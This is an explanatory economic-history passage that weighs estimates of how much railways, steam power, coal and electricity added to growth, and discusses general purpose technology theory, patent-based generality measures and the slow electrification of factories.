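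Fogel's 37 canals would have helped much less than he thought. They would have reduced Hornbeck and Rotemberg's largest estimated loss only from 26.7% to 23.5%, replacing 12% of what the railways contributed. Keeping the railways but doubling their rates would have caused a loss of only 8.7%, because railways at twice the price were still much cheaper than wagons and reached places that no canal could serve.

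If these estimates are roughly right, railway companies received little of the benefit. Hornbeck and Rotemberg calculate that the $8 billion invested in railways by 1890 earned society 48% a year, of which the companies kept only 7%. Nearly all the rest was a spillover, a gain in other activities that the railways' owners were not paid for.

Even the largest estimate does not imply a sudden change in growth. Hornbeck and Rotemberg also calculated that productivity in 1890 would have been 22.3% lower with the railway network of 1850, 15.6% lower with that of 1860, 9.9% lower with that of 1870 and 2.6% lower with that of 1880. The lines built after 1860 therefore added a little over half a percentage point a year to productivity growth over three decades.

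## How much did steam power add to British growth, and when?

Steam engines pumped water out of Britain's mines and powered its cotton mills, its railways and eventually its ships. Nicholas Crafts estimated how much these uses together added to growth between 1760 and 1910. He found that steam added almost nothing during the industrial revolution and added the most between 1850 and 1870.

### Slow adoption and high costs

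Crafts took his horsepower figures from John Kanefsky, who had pieced them together from factory inspectors' returns and other records:

| Year | Steam | Water | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | 10,000 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | 15,000 |
| 1830 | 165,000 | 165,000 | 20,000 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | 10,000 |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | 5,000 |

Steam power did not match water power until 1830, when each supplied 165,000 horsepower, according to Crafts's 2004 paper. (His 2003 working paper gives 160,000, but the later figure agrees with Kanefsky's total of 350,000.) Water power was still growing, and it nearly doubled between 1800 and 1870. Steam power grew more than twelvefold between 1830 and 1870, when mining and cotton still used almost half of it.

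Steam spread slowly mainly because it was expensive. Crafts collected estimates of what one horsepower cost a textile mill in a district with cheap coal, such as Manchester. The annual cost includes coal, labour, interest and depreciation:

| Year | Annual cost per horsepower | Price of engine per horsepower |
|---|---|---|
| 1760 (Newcomen engine at a mine) | £33.5 | £42 |
| 1800 | £20.4 | £56 |
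| 1830 | £20.4 | £60 |
| 1850 | £13.4 | £37 |
| 1870 | £8.0 | £25 |
| 1910 | £4.0 | £15 |

By 1800 steam power cost about two fifths less than in 1760, but its cost did not fall over the next thirty years. Since other prices were falling, steam power became more expensive in real terms. Cornish engineers were making rapid progress in those years, but their engines supplied only 5% to 10% of the country's steam power. Lancashire mill owners had cheap coal and needed reliable engines, and Cornish engines would have cost them more to install.

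High-pressure steam became worthwhile in textile mills only in the early 1840s, when the Lancashire boiler appeared. The annual cost of a horsepower fell by about 60% between 1830 and 1870, and halved again by 1910. But cost does not explain every delay. London's waterworks paid more for coal than Cornish mines did, yet installed no Cornish engine until 1838, partly because people outside Cornwall doubted the reported savings.

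### Calculating steam's contribution

Crafts used a form of growth accounting that separates steam from other capital. Steam can raise output per worker through capital deepening, when each worker has more steam power to use. It can also do so through its own TFP growth, when engines deliver power more cheaply. In symbols:

$$\text{steam's contribution} = s\,g_k + w\,g_A$$

Here s is steam capital's share of national income, and g_k is the growth of steam capital per worker. The second term is TFP growth in the steam-using activity, g_A, multiplied by w, the value of that activity's output as a share of GDP.

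Between 1870 and 1910, horsepower per worker from stationary steam engines grew at 3.9% a year, and income from the engines was 2.2% of national income. Multiplying the two gives a first term of 0.09 percentage points a year.

For the second term, Crafts calculated the savings from cheaper steam power. In 1900 prices, a horsepower cost £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910, which implies TFP growth of 1.7% a year. Saving £3.9 on each of 9.659 million horsepower comes to £37.67 million, or 1.84% of GDP. Spread over forty years, that is 0.05 percentage points a year. Adding the first term brings the total contribution of stationary engines to 0.14 points a year.

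This is a social saving, but it compares new steam engines with older ones rather than with water wheels. The estimate is also rather high, because it applies the whole cost reduction to the horsepower of 1907, which was nearly five times that of 1870. At £4.0 per horsepower, all the horsepower of 1907 cost about 1.9% of GDP. Using that share as the weight w would give 1.9% of 1.7, or only 0.03 points.

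Crafts had better data on output for railways and steamships, so he could apply the formula directly. In 1850–70, for example, railway capital per worker grew at 5.9% a year and income from railway capital was 2.1% of GDP, so this capital contributed 0.12 percentage points to annual growth. TFP on the railways grew at 3.5% a year and their output was 4.0% of GDP, which adds another 0.14 points.

The full results, in percentage points of annual growth in output per worker, are:

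| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

The working paper omits steamships, so its totals are lower after 1850, at 0.38 for 1850–70 and 0.21 for 1870–1910.

Most of the rise after 1830 came from railways. By 1855 the capital invested in them equaled 30% of GDP. Crafts counted all of it as steam capital, though much must have been track, bridges and stations.

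Steamships came later because the early ones burned so much coal that they had little room for cargo. They used 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour in the early nineteenth century, 5 in the early 1850s and about half that by 1870. Even then, a voyage of more than about 3,500 miles was unprofitable. By the 1890s steamships could trade profitably between Britain and the Far East.

Output per worker grew at about 1.15% a year in 1831–73, and at its peak steam supplied roughly a third of that growth. Crafts rightly concludes that steam never dominated British growth, but a third is a large share for one technology. In 1780–1831, steam supplied only about a twentieth of growth, which was also much slower.

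### Eighty years or a hundred?

Crafts's abstract puts steam's peak effect about a hundred years after Watt's invention, while the text of his article gives a lag of about 80 years. He does not explain the difference, but the dates suggest that both figures refer to the same period. Steam's contribution was largest from 1850 to 1870, which is 81 to 101 years after Watt's patent. Counting from Newcomen's engine of 1712 would make the delay about 140 to 160 years.

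Crafts found little support for some economists' suggestion that British growth slowed late in the nineteenth century because the gains from steam ran out before electricity was ready to replace it. Growth in industrial output per worker fell from 1.5% a year in 1831–71 to 0.8% in 1871–1911, but the contribution from giving industrial workers more steam power rose from 0.18 percentage points a year in 1830–70 to 0.39 in 1870–1910.

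### Steam and computing

Crafts compared steam in Britain with information and communications technology (ICT) in the United States, using estimates by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel. ICT added 0.68 percentage points a year to American growth in output per worker in 1974–90, 0.87 in 1991–95 and 1.79 in 1996–2001. Even the lowest of these figures is well above steam's peak of 0.41.

Part of the gap comes from how statisticians measure prices. If a new computer is twice as powerful as the old one and costs the same, American statisticians record the price as having roughly halved. Crafts estimates that this practice adds a little under 0.2 points to computing's contribution. Without it, the figure for 1974–90 would be about 0.5, still higher than steam's.

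Steam's effect lasted longer, though. Its annual contributions add up to about 25 percentage points over the 80 years from 1830 to 1910, compared with about 27 for computing over the 28 years from 1974 to 2001.

In the 1980s, the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Crafts thought that computing had raised productivity quite quickly compared with steam, and that the real puzzle was why people had expected so much so soon.

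### Benefits outside the calculation

Like Crafts after him, Nick von Tunzelmann found that steam mattered little before 1830. In *Steam Power and British Industrialization to 1860* (1978), he estimated that replacing every stationary steam engine in Britain in 1800 with water and wind power would have cost about 0.2% of national income. He relied on a count of 1,330 engines built in the eighteenth century, which later research raised to about 2,500. Even if the cost rose in proportion, it would still be less than 0.4%.

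Neither calculation includes spillovers. If steam led textile manufacturers to invent better machines, for instance, the benefit would not appear in the cost of a horsepower. Von Tunzelmann looked for such cases and found that inventors had originally developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other kinds of power. He thought steam's influence on other techniques was minor until the late 1840s.

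Steam's spillovers may have been larger later. In 1849 the American engineer George Corliss patented an engine with improved valves, which used less fuel and ran more smoothly. Nathan Rosenberg and Manuel Trajtenberg argued in 2001 that the Corliss engine freed manufacturers from riverside sites and let them move to cities, where they could build larger factories close to suppliers and workers. They showed that American places with more Corliss engines also gained more population, though this does not prove that the engines caused the growth. They found no clear case in which the engine had prompted inventions in the industries that used it.

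Britain got its first Corliss engine in 1861, so any spillovers from it would raise only the post-1850 estimates of steam's contribution. Crafts expected spillovers in general to strengthen his conclusion about timing, though they could change the comparison with computing.

### Did the inspectors miss half the engines?

Bottomley's *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70* (2024) challenged the horsepower figures. Factory inspectors reported only on textile mills until 1860, and their return for 1870 still left out many small workshops. Bottomley used makers' registers, newspapers, trade directories and tax records to compile his own list of steam engines in Suffolk, a farming county with no mines.

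The return for 1870 recorded 1,792 horsepower in Suffolk. Bottomley found about 3,600 in the same industries and another 1,500 in flour mills, land drainage and other uses that the return did not cover. From these figures he estimated that the United Kingdom had 3.30 million steam horsepower in 1870, 60% more than Kanefsky had estimated.

The national estimate is less secure than the count for Suffolk. Bottomley assumed that inspectors had missed the same proportion of steam power in manufacturing everywhere, which means doubling the figure for Lancashire's mills because of what inspectors overlooked in places like Suffolk's breweries and fertiliser works. Large cotton mills were surely harder to miss, so the estimate may be too high. But it may also be too low, because Suffolk's inspector was unusually diligent and Bottomley left out portable engines, which were common on farms.

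If he is right and the horsepower of 1850 needs the same correction, the contribution of stationary engines in 1850–70 would rise from 0.12 to about 0.19 percentage points a year, and steam's total from 0.41 to 0.48. But the timing of steam's contribution would hardly change. Suffolk itself had only 16 known engines in 1837, and its steam power doubled every six or seven years after that.

Bottomley also objects to the assumption that other sources of power could always have replaced steam at some cost. From 1875, four pumping stations with a combined 2,528 horsepower moved London's sewage. A good water wheel produced about 40 horsepower, and he doubts that any stream along the route could have supported even one wheel of that size. Even in the small town of Bury St Edmunds, the river could not supply the roughly 8 horsepower needed to pump drinking water.

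This is a strong objection to von Tunzelmann's method, at least for the later nineteenth century. It applies less directly to Crafts's method, because he did not compare steam with water. But he valued steam power at its price, so his figures leave out the extra benefit to a town that had no other way to remove its sewage and would have paid far more.

### Growth without steam

Crafts warned that his estimates don't show how much slower growth would have been without steam. If nobody had built steam engines, investors would have put some of the money into water wheels, canals or something else that also raised output. But other investments would have been less attractive, because a mill full of machines is worth little without enough power to drive them. The first effect makes 0.41 points an overestimate of what Britain would have lost in 1850–70, and the second makes it an underestimate.

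Fogel thought only TFP growth should count, since the capital invested in steam would have earned a normal return elsewhere. On that view, steam contributed 0.04 percentage points a year to growth in 1830–50, 0.21 in 1850–70 and 0.16 in 1870–1910. The peak is half as high as when capital is included, but it comes in the same period.

In *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (2010), the historian E. A. Wrigley asked instead why the growth of the industrial revolution did not soon end, as earlier periods of growth had, and concluded that the reason was coal.

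Before coal, nearly all energy came from plants. Wood supplied heat, while crops fed the people and animals that did most of the work. In Tudor England, according to the economics website VoxEU, people and draught animals supplied about half of the energy used. Wrigley called this an organic economy. Making more iron required more charcoal and so more woodland, and more horse transport required more land for fodder. Because land was limited, growth in one activity eventually took land from another.

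Suppose that an acre of woodland, cut no faster than it regrows, yields as much heat each year as a ton of coal. Replacing 15 million tons of coal a year would then take 15 million acres of woodland, nearly half the area of England. Coal miners could draw on plant growth stored over millions of years. Wrigley argued in *The Path to Sustained Growth* that large-scale iron production and railways would have been impossible with only the energy that plants captured each year.

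Coal could lift the limit on heat without steam engines, and at first it was mostly used that way. Households, brewers and brickmakers had long burned it for heat, and Soft Machines' *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels* cites an estimate that steam engines used only a tenth of England's coal by 1800. The limit on mechanical power remained until steam engines could do a wide range of work cheaply, which Crafts's figures suggest was well into the nineteenth century.

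Wrigley and Crafts can therefore both be right. Growth accounting measures what an input added at the prices people paid, and abundant coal was cheap. But if coal removed a limit that would otherwise have stopped growth, its benefit includes all the later growth in other industries that the limit would have prevented. We can't tell from Crafts's estimates whether there was such a limit.

### What coal rents can tell us

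In *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1740-1869*, an early version of their 2007 article, Clark and Jacks questioned the importance of coal itself. Output from the north-eastern coalfield grew twelvefold between the 1740s and the 1860s, while the real price of coal in London nearly halved. They attributed the fall in price to cheaper shipping and lower taxes, because the price at the pithead rose slightly. They argued that mining had improved little, and that Britain could have expanded its coal output at any time before 1760 if there had been enough demand.

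Their evidence comes from more than 200 leases, which show what mine operators paid landowners for each ton of coal. An owner can always leave coal in the ground and sell it later. Waiting pays if:

$$E(p_{t+1}) - c \ge (1+r)(p_t - c)$$

Here p is the price of coal, c is the cost of mining it from a given seam, r is the annual return on other investments, and E marks an expected value. If owners of shallow seams had expected coal to become much harder to mine, they would have held their coal back for higher prices unless they could lease it immediately for a high rent.

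Clark and Jacks simulated a coalfield in which the cost of mining rose from 4.5 to 23 shillings a ton over forty years. Rents there in the 1740s would have been about 42% of the pithead price, but actual rents averaged about 10%. Coal owners also paid £300 a year to keep one colliery near the Tyne closed from 1734 to 1776. They would not have needed to if its owner had expected its coal to become much more valuable. Clark and Jacks concluded that England's coal reserves added very little to its income.

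The low rents show that landowners did not expect a shortage, but they do not show why. Newcomen engines had been draining coal mines since 1712, and landowners who expected pumps to keep improving would also have accepted low rents. In that case, the rents would be compatible with a mining industry that depended on new techniques.

Low rents are also a poor guide to what coal was worth to the people who burned it. Drinking water, for example, is usually cheap because it is plentiful, though people can't live without it. Clark and Jacks have a better argument against the idea that a breakthrough in mining set off the industrial revolution. If the coal had been accessible for decades, something else must explain why demand for it grew when it did. Wrigley could still be right that coal allowed growth to continue once it had begun.

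### Steam and coal by region

Nuvolari, Verspagen and von Tunzelmann, in *The Early Diffusion of the Steam Engine in Britain, 1700–1800*, compared the number of steam engines in each county with coal prices, sites for water power, textile mills and blast furnaces. Drawing on their work, Bottomley describes the price of coal as one of the main influences on where people installed engines. He thinks the same was true in Suffolk, where steam spread after better coastal shipping made coal cheaper.

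In *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution*, the economists Alan Fernihough and Kevin O'Rourke found that European cities near coalfields had larger populations from 1800 onward, once technologies that used coal had become available. People may have dug more mines near towns that were already growing, which would exaggerate coal's importance. To address this, they also used distance from Carboniferous rocks, which often contain coal and which no town could have influenced, and still found that coal had a strong effect.

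This is good evidence that coal shaped where Europe's cities grew, but weaker evidence about total growth, because cities near coalfields may have grown by drawing people from other places.

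## What makes a technology general purpose, and can patents show it?

Crafts treated steam as a general purpose technology (GPT), but historians who looked for inventions that steam power had prompted in other industries found few. The economists who coined the term, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, had made such inventions part of its definition. In *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth"?* (1995), they gave three criteria: many sectors use the technology, it keeps improving long after its introduction, and it makes innovation more worthwhile for its users. They called the last of these innovational complementarity.

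### Why both sides invest too little

Suppose one firm could develop a better electric motor, and a manufacturer could redesign his factory around electric motors. Either project alone is worth £40 a year, but the two together are worth £160. Each project therefore adds three times as much, £120 a year, if the other is also carried out.

If each project costs £70 a year, the two together bring in £160 for £140, so both are worth doing for society. But the motor's price divides the gain between the two firms. If each gets half, a manufacturer who is certain that the better motor is coming receives only £60 of the £120 that his redesign adds, which is less than the £70 it costs him. The same is true for the motor maker, so neither project goes ahead.

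If each project costs only £50, a firm gains £10 when the other also invests, but loses £30 when the other does not. Each firm may then wait for the other to invest, even though both would profit if they both invested.

Having many users makes the problem worse. A brewer who rebuilds his plant around electric motors enlarges the market for them and gives their makers a reason to improve them. Textile mills then get better motors too, but the brewer has no reason to count their gain when he decides whether to rebuild. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that makers and users of a GPT would both innovate too little and too late. Their theory gives a reason for slow progress after a breakthrough but does not predict how long the slow period will last.

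### Why output might fall first

Elhanan Helpman and Trajtenberg went further in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (1998). In their model, a new GPT is useless until somebody has developed components that work with it, and developing them takes workers away from production. Output is:

$$Y = \lambda\, n^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}\, X$$

Here λ is the productivity of the technology, n is the number of different components available for it, and X is the number of workers who make them. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, measures how easily one component can replace another. If α is one half, the exponent is 1 and output is λnX.

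Imagine an economy with 100 workers and an old technology with a productivity of 1 and 100 components. A new technology arrives that is twice as productive but has no components, and ten workers leave production to develop some:

| Stage | λ | n | X | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old technology | 1 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Researchers at work, old technology still in use | 1 | 100 | 90 | 9,000 |
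| Producers switch to the new technology | 2 | 50 | 90 | 9,000 |
| New technology has as many components as the old | 2 | 100 | 90 | 18,000 |
| Researchers return to production | 2 | 100 | 100 | 20,000 |

Producers keep using the old technology until the new one has 50 components, because with fewer the new one would yield less than the old. Until then, spending on research brings no return. Output falls by a tenth at the start and later doubles.

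The hypothetical figure of ten researchers in a hundred exaggerates the slump. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt objected in 1998 that research employs only about 2.5% of the workforce, so moving people into it can reduce output only slightly. They also pointed out that the model's slump begins as soon as the technology arrives, whereas historians had described slowdowns decades later.

The American record gives the model some support. In *General purpose technologies*, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) found that productivity growth tended to be lower in the eras of electrification (1894–1930) and information technology (from 1971) than at other times. But slower growth is not the same as a fall in output, and many other things can slow growth over more than thirty years.

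Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's original theory does not require a slump. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, point out that only the first models after it made a slowdown or a surge inevitable, and did so by design. In later models, a series of GPTs can sustain growth without either.

### Macroinventions and general purpose technologies

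Whether an invention is a macroinvention depends on how the idea arose, while GPT status depends on what people later do with it. The hot-air balloon is a macroinvention in Mokyr's sense, but few industries had any use for it, so it is not a GPT. Bekar and colleagues count the three-masted sailing ship as a GPT because it carried every kind of cargo and opened the oceans to regular trade. It is not a macroinvention, however, because fifteenth-century shipbuilders developed it by combining two clear precedents, the square sails of northern Europe and the triangular sails of the Mediterranean.

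An invention can also matter a great deal without being general purpose. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, give the light bulb as an example. It raised productivity growth while people were adopting it. Once most of them had it, the effect on growth faded, though output per hour stayed higher. A GPT can raise growth for longer because its users keep inventing new uses for it.

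A macroinvention can be dated, at least roughly, but a technology becomes a GPT gradually. Bekar and colleagues give the example of the electronic computer, which clearly was not a GPT in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990, with no obvious moment when it changed. Some candidates never become GPTs. Hydrogen fuel cells could in principle have very wide uses, but engineers have not made them efficient enough for most of the economy to adopt. A sudden invention can therefore be the start of a GPT, but it usually becomes general purpose later.

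This makes it difficult to agree on a list. In *Economic Transformations* (2005), Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar named 24 GPTs, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. The list includes writing, bronze, printing, the railway and the motor vehicle, as well as ways of organising work such as the factory system and mass production. Other scholars accept only steam, electricity and perhaps computing as GPTs since the industrial revolution. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) includes chemical engineering, which is not among the 24.

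Part of the disagreement is about whether a technology with one basic function can qualify. Railways only provide transport, but almost every industry needs it, so Bekar and colleagues include them. They also require that a GPT have no close substitutes. Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, reject this condition because almost every GPT has had substitutes. In the 1930s, for example, British gas and electricity companies competed hard for household customers.

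Railways and steam engines also had substitutes. Canals and wagons could have carried most of the railways' freight, as Fogel's calculations assumed, and water wheels drove many of the same kinds of mills as steam. Bekar and colleagues' condition concerns the many applications that would not work without the technology, as a computer would not work without electricity. But people develop most of those applications after the technology has spread, so the condition is easier to apply to an old technology than to a new one.

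### The generality index

Economists have used patents to look for a more objective test. An American patent lists the earlier patents on which it builds, and an official examiner has the final say over the list. If later patents in many fields cite an invention, that suggests that inventors in many fields have used the idea. The generality index for patent i measures how widely the citations are spread:

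$$G_i = 1 - \sum_j s_{ij}^2$$

Here s is the share of later citations that come from field j. If all come from one field, the index is 1 − 1 = 0. If they come equally from four fields, it is 1 − 4 × (¼)² = 0.75. If one of the four supplies 70% and the others 10% each, it falls to 0.48.

The index is too low on average when a patent has few citations. Suppose an invention is equally useful in four fields but has received only two citations. There is a one in four chance that both come from the same field, which gives an index of 0. Otherwise the index is 0.5. The average is therefore 0.375, half the true value of 0.75. *Uncovering GPTs with Patent Data* (Hall and Trajtenberg, 2004) corrects for this by multiplying the index by N/(N − 1), where N is the number of citations. With two citations, this doubles the average to 0.75. The correction works only on average, and a single patent with two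 citations still scores either 0 or 1.

Truncation, the loss of citations that come after the data end, makes recent patents look less general. More than half of a patent's citations typically come within six years of its application, but the rest can take decades. In Hall and Trajtenberg's data, which end in 2002, average generality begins to fall steeply for patents from about 1993–95 because there had been less time for anyone to cite them, not because inventions had suddenly become narrower.

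A third bias comes from how officials divide technology into fields. The American system had a series of classes for what was essentially one large branch of chemistry, while some branches of physics had a single class. If officials split one class into four equal parts, the score of a patent cited only within that class could rise from 0 to 0.75 without any change in how the patent is used. The index also treats two neighbouring branches of chemistry as if they were as far apart as chemistry and printing.

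No correction can recover inventions that nobody patented. The Cornish engineers largely gave up patents just as their engines became the best in Britain, and the factory system could not appear in patent records as an invention. Conversely, from the mid-1980s some semiconductor firms built up large collections of patents to protect themselves in lawsuits, which increased citations in their field for reasons that had little to do with technology.

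Hall and Trajtenberg used data on nearly three million American patents granted from 1967 to 1999. They concentrated on the 780 most cited and tried several tests for identifying general purpose technologies. Generality alone mostly picked out chemical patents. Long delays before citation mostly picked out old and slow-moving fields such as packaging, though they had expected such delays for general purpose technologies because these spread slowly.

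They then looked for patents that ranked in the top fifth of the 780 on all three of these measures: generality, the generality of the patents that cited them, and growth in the number of patents in their class. Twenty patents qualified, and 18 of them concerned computing and communications, mostly software and internet commerce. The other two were a process useful in making paper and treating sewage, and a surgical thread that the body absorbs.

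Hall and Trajtenberg called this a qualified success, but the main evidence that the test worked is that it picked out the technology most economists already considered the GPT of the time. One of the 20 patents also shows how loosely one can be connected to the technology it supposedly represents. Its owners asserted it against Microsoft and Apple over electronic commerce, but its inventor applied for it in 1983 and probably did not have the internet in mind.

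### Was electricity a general purpose technology?

Electricity is a good case for testing whether patents can identify a GPT, because nearly everyone who uses the concept counts electricity as one. In *Was Electricity a General Purpose Technology?* (2004), Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas compared electrical, chemical and mechanical patents of the 1920s that belonged to publicly traded American companies. Electrical patents were the fastest-growing group, but they had lower generality scores than chemical patents and received fewer citations. Moser and Nicholas concluded that electricity did not fit the description of a GPT.

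In *Unravelling the Trail of a GPT*, Petralia (2017) applied three other measures to American patents from the mid-nineteenth century to 1930 and beyond, and reached the opposite conclusion. The first measure is growth. Electrical and electronic inventions rose from about 1% of patents in 1850 to almost 10% in 1930, faster than any other large group.

For the second measure, he searched the text of patents outside the electrical field for words related to electricity. These words appeared in fewer than 5% of non-electrical classes in 1850 and more than 80% by the end of the 1930s.

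The third measure uses the fact that officials can put one patent into several classes if it makes claims in more than one field. For electrical, chemical and mechanical inventions, Petralia counted the classes outside each group that shared patents with it. Electrical inventions began with very few such classes, but by the early 1920s they had more than chemical or mechanical inventions.

The conclusions differ mainly because the two studies measure use at different times. Computerised citation records began in 1975, so Moser and Nicholas had to judge inventions of the 1920s by citations made half a century later. By then, much of the electrical knowledge of the 1920s was either obsolete or so familiar that nobody needed to cite a patent for it. Petralia looked at how inventors in other fields used electricity at the time, which is closer to what Bresnahan and Trajtenberg meant by a general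 purpose technology.

Citations can also fail to show that an invention depends on electricity. Petralia's example is a patent that Ampex received in 1960 for a magnetic tape recorder. Its description is full of electrical terms, but the patents it cites are all in computing, communications and mechanical engineering. The large number of patent classes for chemistry, which troubled Hall and Trajtenberg, may also have helped chemical patents score well in Moser and Nicholas's comparison.

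Petralia's measures are easier to satisfy, though. A class seems to count as a user of electricity once electrical vocabulary appears in it, which is more likely the more patents the class contains. His vocabulary figures cover only electricity, so they do not show whether words for gears or valves would have appeared just as widely. The third measure slightly favours small groups, because they have more outside classes to combine with. Electrical inventions had 54 classes of their own and about 380 others, while mechanical inventions had about 120 of their own and about 310 others.

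Petralia (2020), in *Mapping General Purpose Technologies with Patent Data*, dealt with part of this problem by applying the measures more widely, with computing as a second example. The accompanying dataset, *GPT Indicators* (2020), has yearly figures for every American patent class since 1920. He also found that sectors with more patents in GPTs grew faster. GPTs may have helped them grow, but growing sectors also have more money for research and more reason to patent.

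*In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology* (2007) rejects patents as a way of studying productivity and uses Swedish industrial records instead. It applies cointegration, which tests whether two quantities that both drift over time keep a stable long-run relationship. Electrification clearly raised industrial output per unit of energy, but this finding applies to broad branches that used electricity for several purposes, and it concerns the productivity of energy, not the productivity of all inputs together.

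On balance, the patents support the claim that inventors in many fields were using electricity by the 1920s, but they cannot show how much it added to output. Measuring that requires figures for the industries themselves, which are less favourable to the theory.

### Does economic history need the concept?

Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth*, collected data on the use of electricity in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan in the early twentieth century. If GPTs bring a productivity bonus, as many models assume, it should appear wherever factories electrified. They found no such general boost, and the gains varied widely from one country to another. The American experience, on which much of the theory relies, was therefore not typical. (Why factories took so long to gain from electric motors is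 a matter for the next section.)

In *Does Economic History Need GPTs?* (2008), the American economic historian Alexander Field asked whether the category helps historians at all. In a later book, which Bekar and colleagues quote, he argued that generality and importance are different things. The cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibres from their seeds, did only one job but may have had a large effect on productivity. The felt-tipped pen has uses in every office and workshop, but it was only a little better than earlier pens. Historians can measure how much a technology mattered directly, by its social saving or its contribution to TFP, whether or not it is general purpose.

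Bekar and colleagues accept that technologies that are not general purpose, such as the cotton gin, can have large effects. They exclude the felt-tipped pen because it has many close substitutes. Cave and colleagues reject the condition about substitutes, but the pen also fails Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's original criteria, because it has had little scope for improvement and has prompted few inventions among the people who write with it.

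Field could also point to the disagreement over lists. Bekar and colleagues reply that most categories in economics have blurred boundaries. Nobody can say exactly how many firms an industry needs to be competitive rather than an oligopoly, which has a few large sellers, but economists still find it useful to study the two separately.

They respond to tests like Ristuccia and Solomou's by arguing that a GPT should be defined by its technical characteristics and its links with other technologies, not by its effect on the whole economy. On this definition, the lack of a general boost is evidence against particular models but not against electricity's status as a GPT. The theory of complementarity also gives a reason for the variation between countries, since the gain from electric power depends on what its users invent and invest in alongside it.

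This defence is reasonable, and it avoids the circular argument of calling a technology general purpose because growth rose and then explaining the growth by the technology. But it removes most of what made the idea attractive for explaining growth. If a GPT may or may not be followed by a slump, a surge or any visible change in productivity, a historian who knows that steam or electricity was one cannot infer what happened to output. Bekar and colleagues make their case mainly for growth theorists, who need a way to represent technology as more than a single number in an equation. They allow that economic historians, who ask different questions, may reasonably find the concept less useful.

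## Why do better technologies take decades to replace old ones?

American manufacturers began to drive machines with electric motors in 1883, but motors did not make up half of their power capacity until about 1919. The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), where he compared it with the slow effect of computers on measured productivity. Robert Solow had remarked that computers could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and an observer in 1900 could have said the same of dynamos, the machines that generate electricity. But David (1989) had warned that the analogy has many limitations if people take it too literally.

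### From shafts to motors

In most nineteenth-century factories, a single steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks of this system. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work.

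At first, owners who bought a motor put it where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts. In 1895 one motor at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms. Group drive appeared in the early 1890s. General Electric's works at Schenectady used 43 motors this way, each turning a fairly short shaft for one group of machines. In unit drive, every machine had its own motor and the shafts were eliminated. A few manufacturers tried this before 1900, but it did not become the usual method until the 1920s. One shoe factory in Maine was still using motors to turn its old line shafts in 1962.

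Devine also compiled the capacity of the equipment that drove machines in American factories, in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*. Direct drive means that steam, water or an internal combustion engine turned the machines without electricity:

| Year | Direct drive (thousand horsepower) | Electric motors (thousand horsepower) | Electric share |
|---|---|---|---|
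| 1889 | 5,832 | 16 | 0.3% |
| 1899 | 9,378 | 475 | 5% |
| 1909 | 13,981 | 4,582 | 25% |
| 1919 | 13,782 | 15,612 | 53% |
| 1929 | 9,314 | 33,844 | 78% |
| 1939 | 7,228 | 44,827 | 86% |

The later shares overstate how much of the work electricity did. A motor that drives a group of machines only has to meet the group's average load plus a margin, but a motor on a single machine has to meet that machine's peak load. Unit drive, which gives each machine its own motor, therefore often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive. Suppose two identical workshops each have a 100-horsepower steam engine, and one replaces it with separate motors totalling 500 horsepower. Electricity then does half the work but has 83% of the capacity.

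### Why the gain needed new buildings

Electric drive saved energy, but this was a minor benefit. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, and fuel or bought electricity made up only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so even the largest saving in this range was less than 1% of costs. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

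The larger benefit came from rearranging the factory. Without shafts, manufacturers could place machines in the order they were used, so materials did not travel back and forth. Overhead cranes could run where belts had been, and skylights could replace dark and greasy ceilings. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported that output often rose by 20% to 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. His figures came from manufacturers who had already chosen electricity, so they may not be typical.

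Some of this was possible in an old building. The US Government Printing Office, for example, fitted in forty more presses after it removed its shafts. But factories with several storeys and heavy roofs suited the old system. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, argue that the full benefit came with lighter, single-storey factories, which owners built in large numbers only in the 1920s. Manufacturing TFP grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929, after three decades of growth below 1% a year. David and Wright attribute this surge to electrification together with changes in the labour market after mass immigration ended.

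For a long time, nobody could check these arguments against the records of individual factories, because the census forms had been destroyed. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, instead used reports that North Carolina's labour department collected from manufacturers. Between 1905 and 1926, the share of the state's cotton mills using electricity rose from 5% to 83%. When a mill electrified, its TFP rose by about 9% relative to mills that did not.

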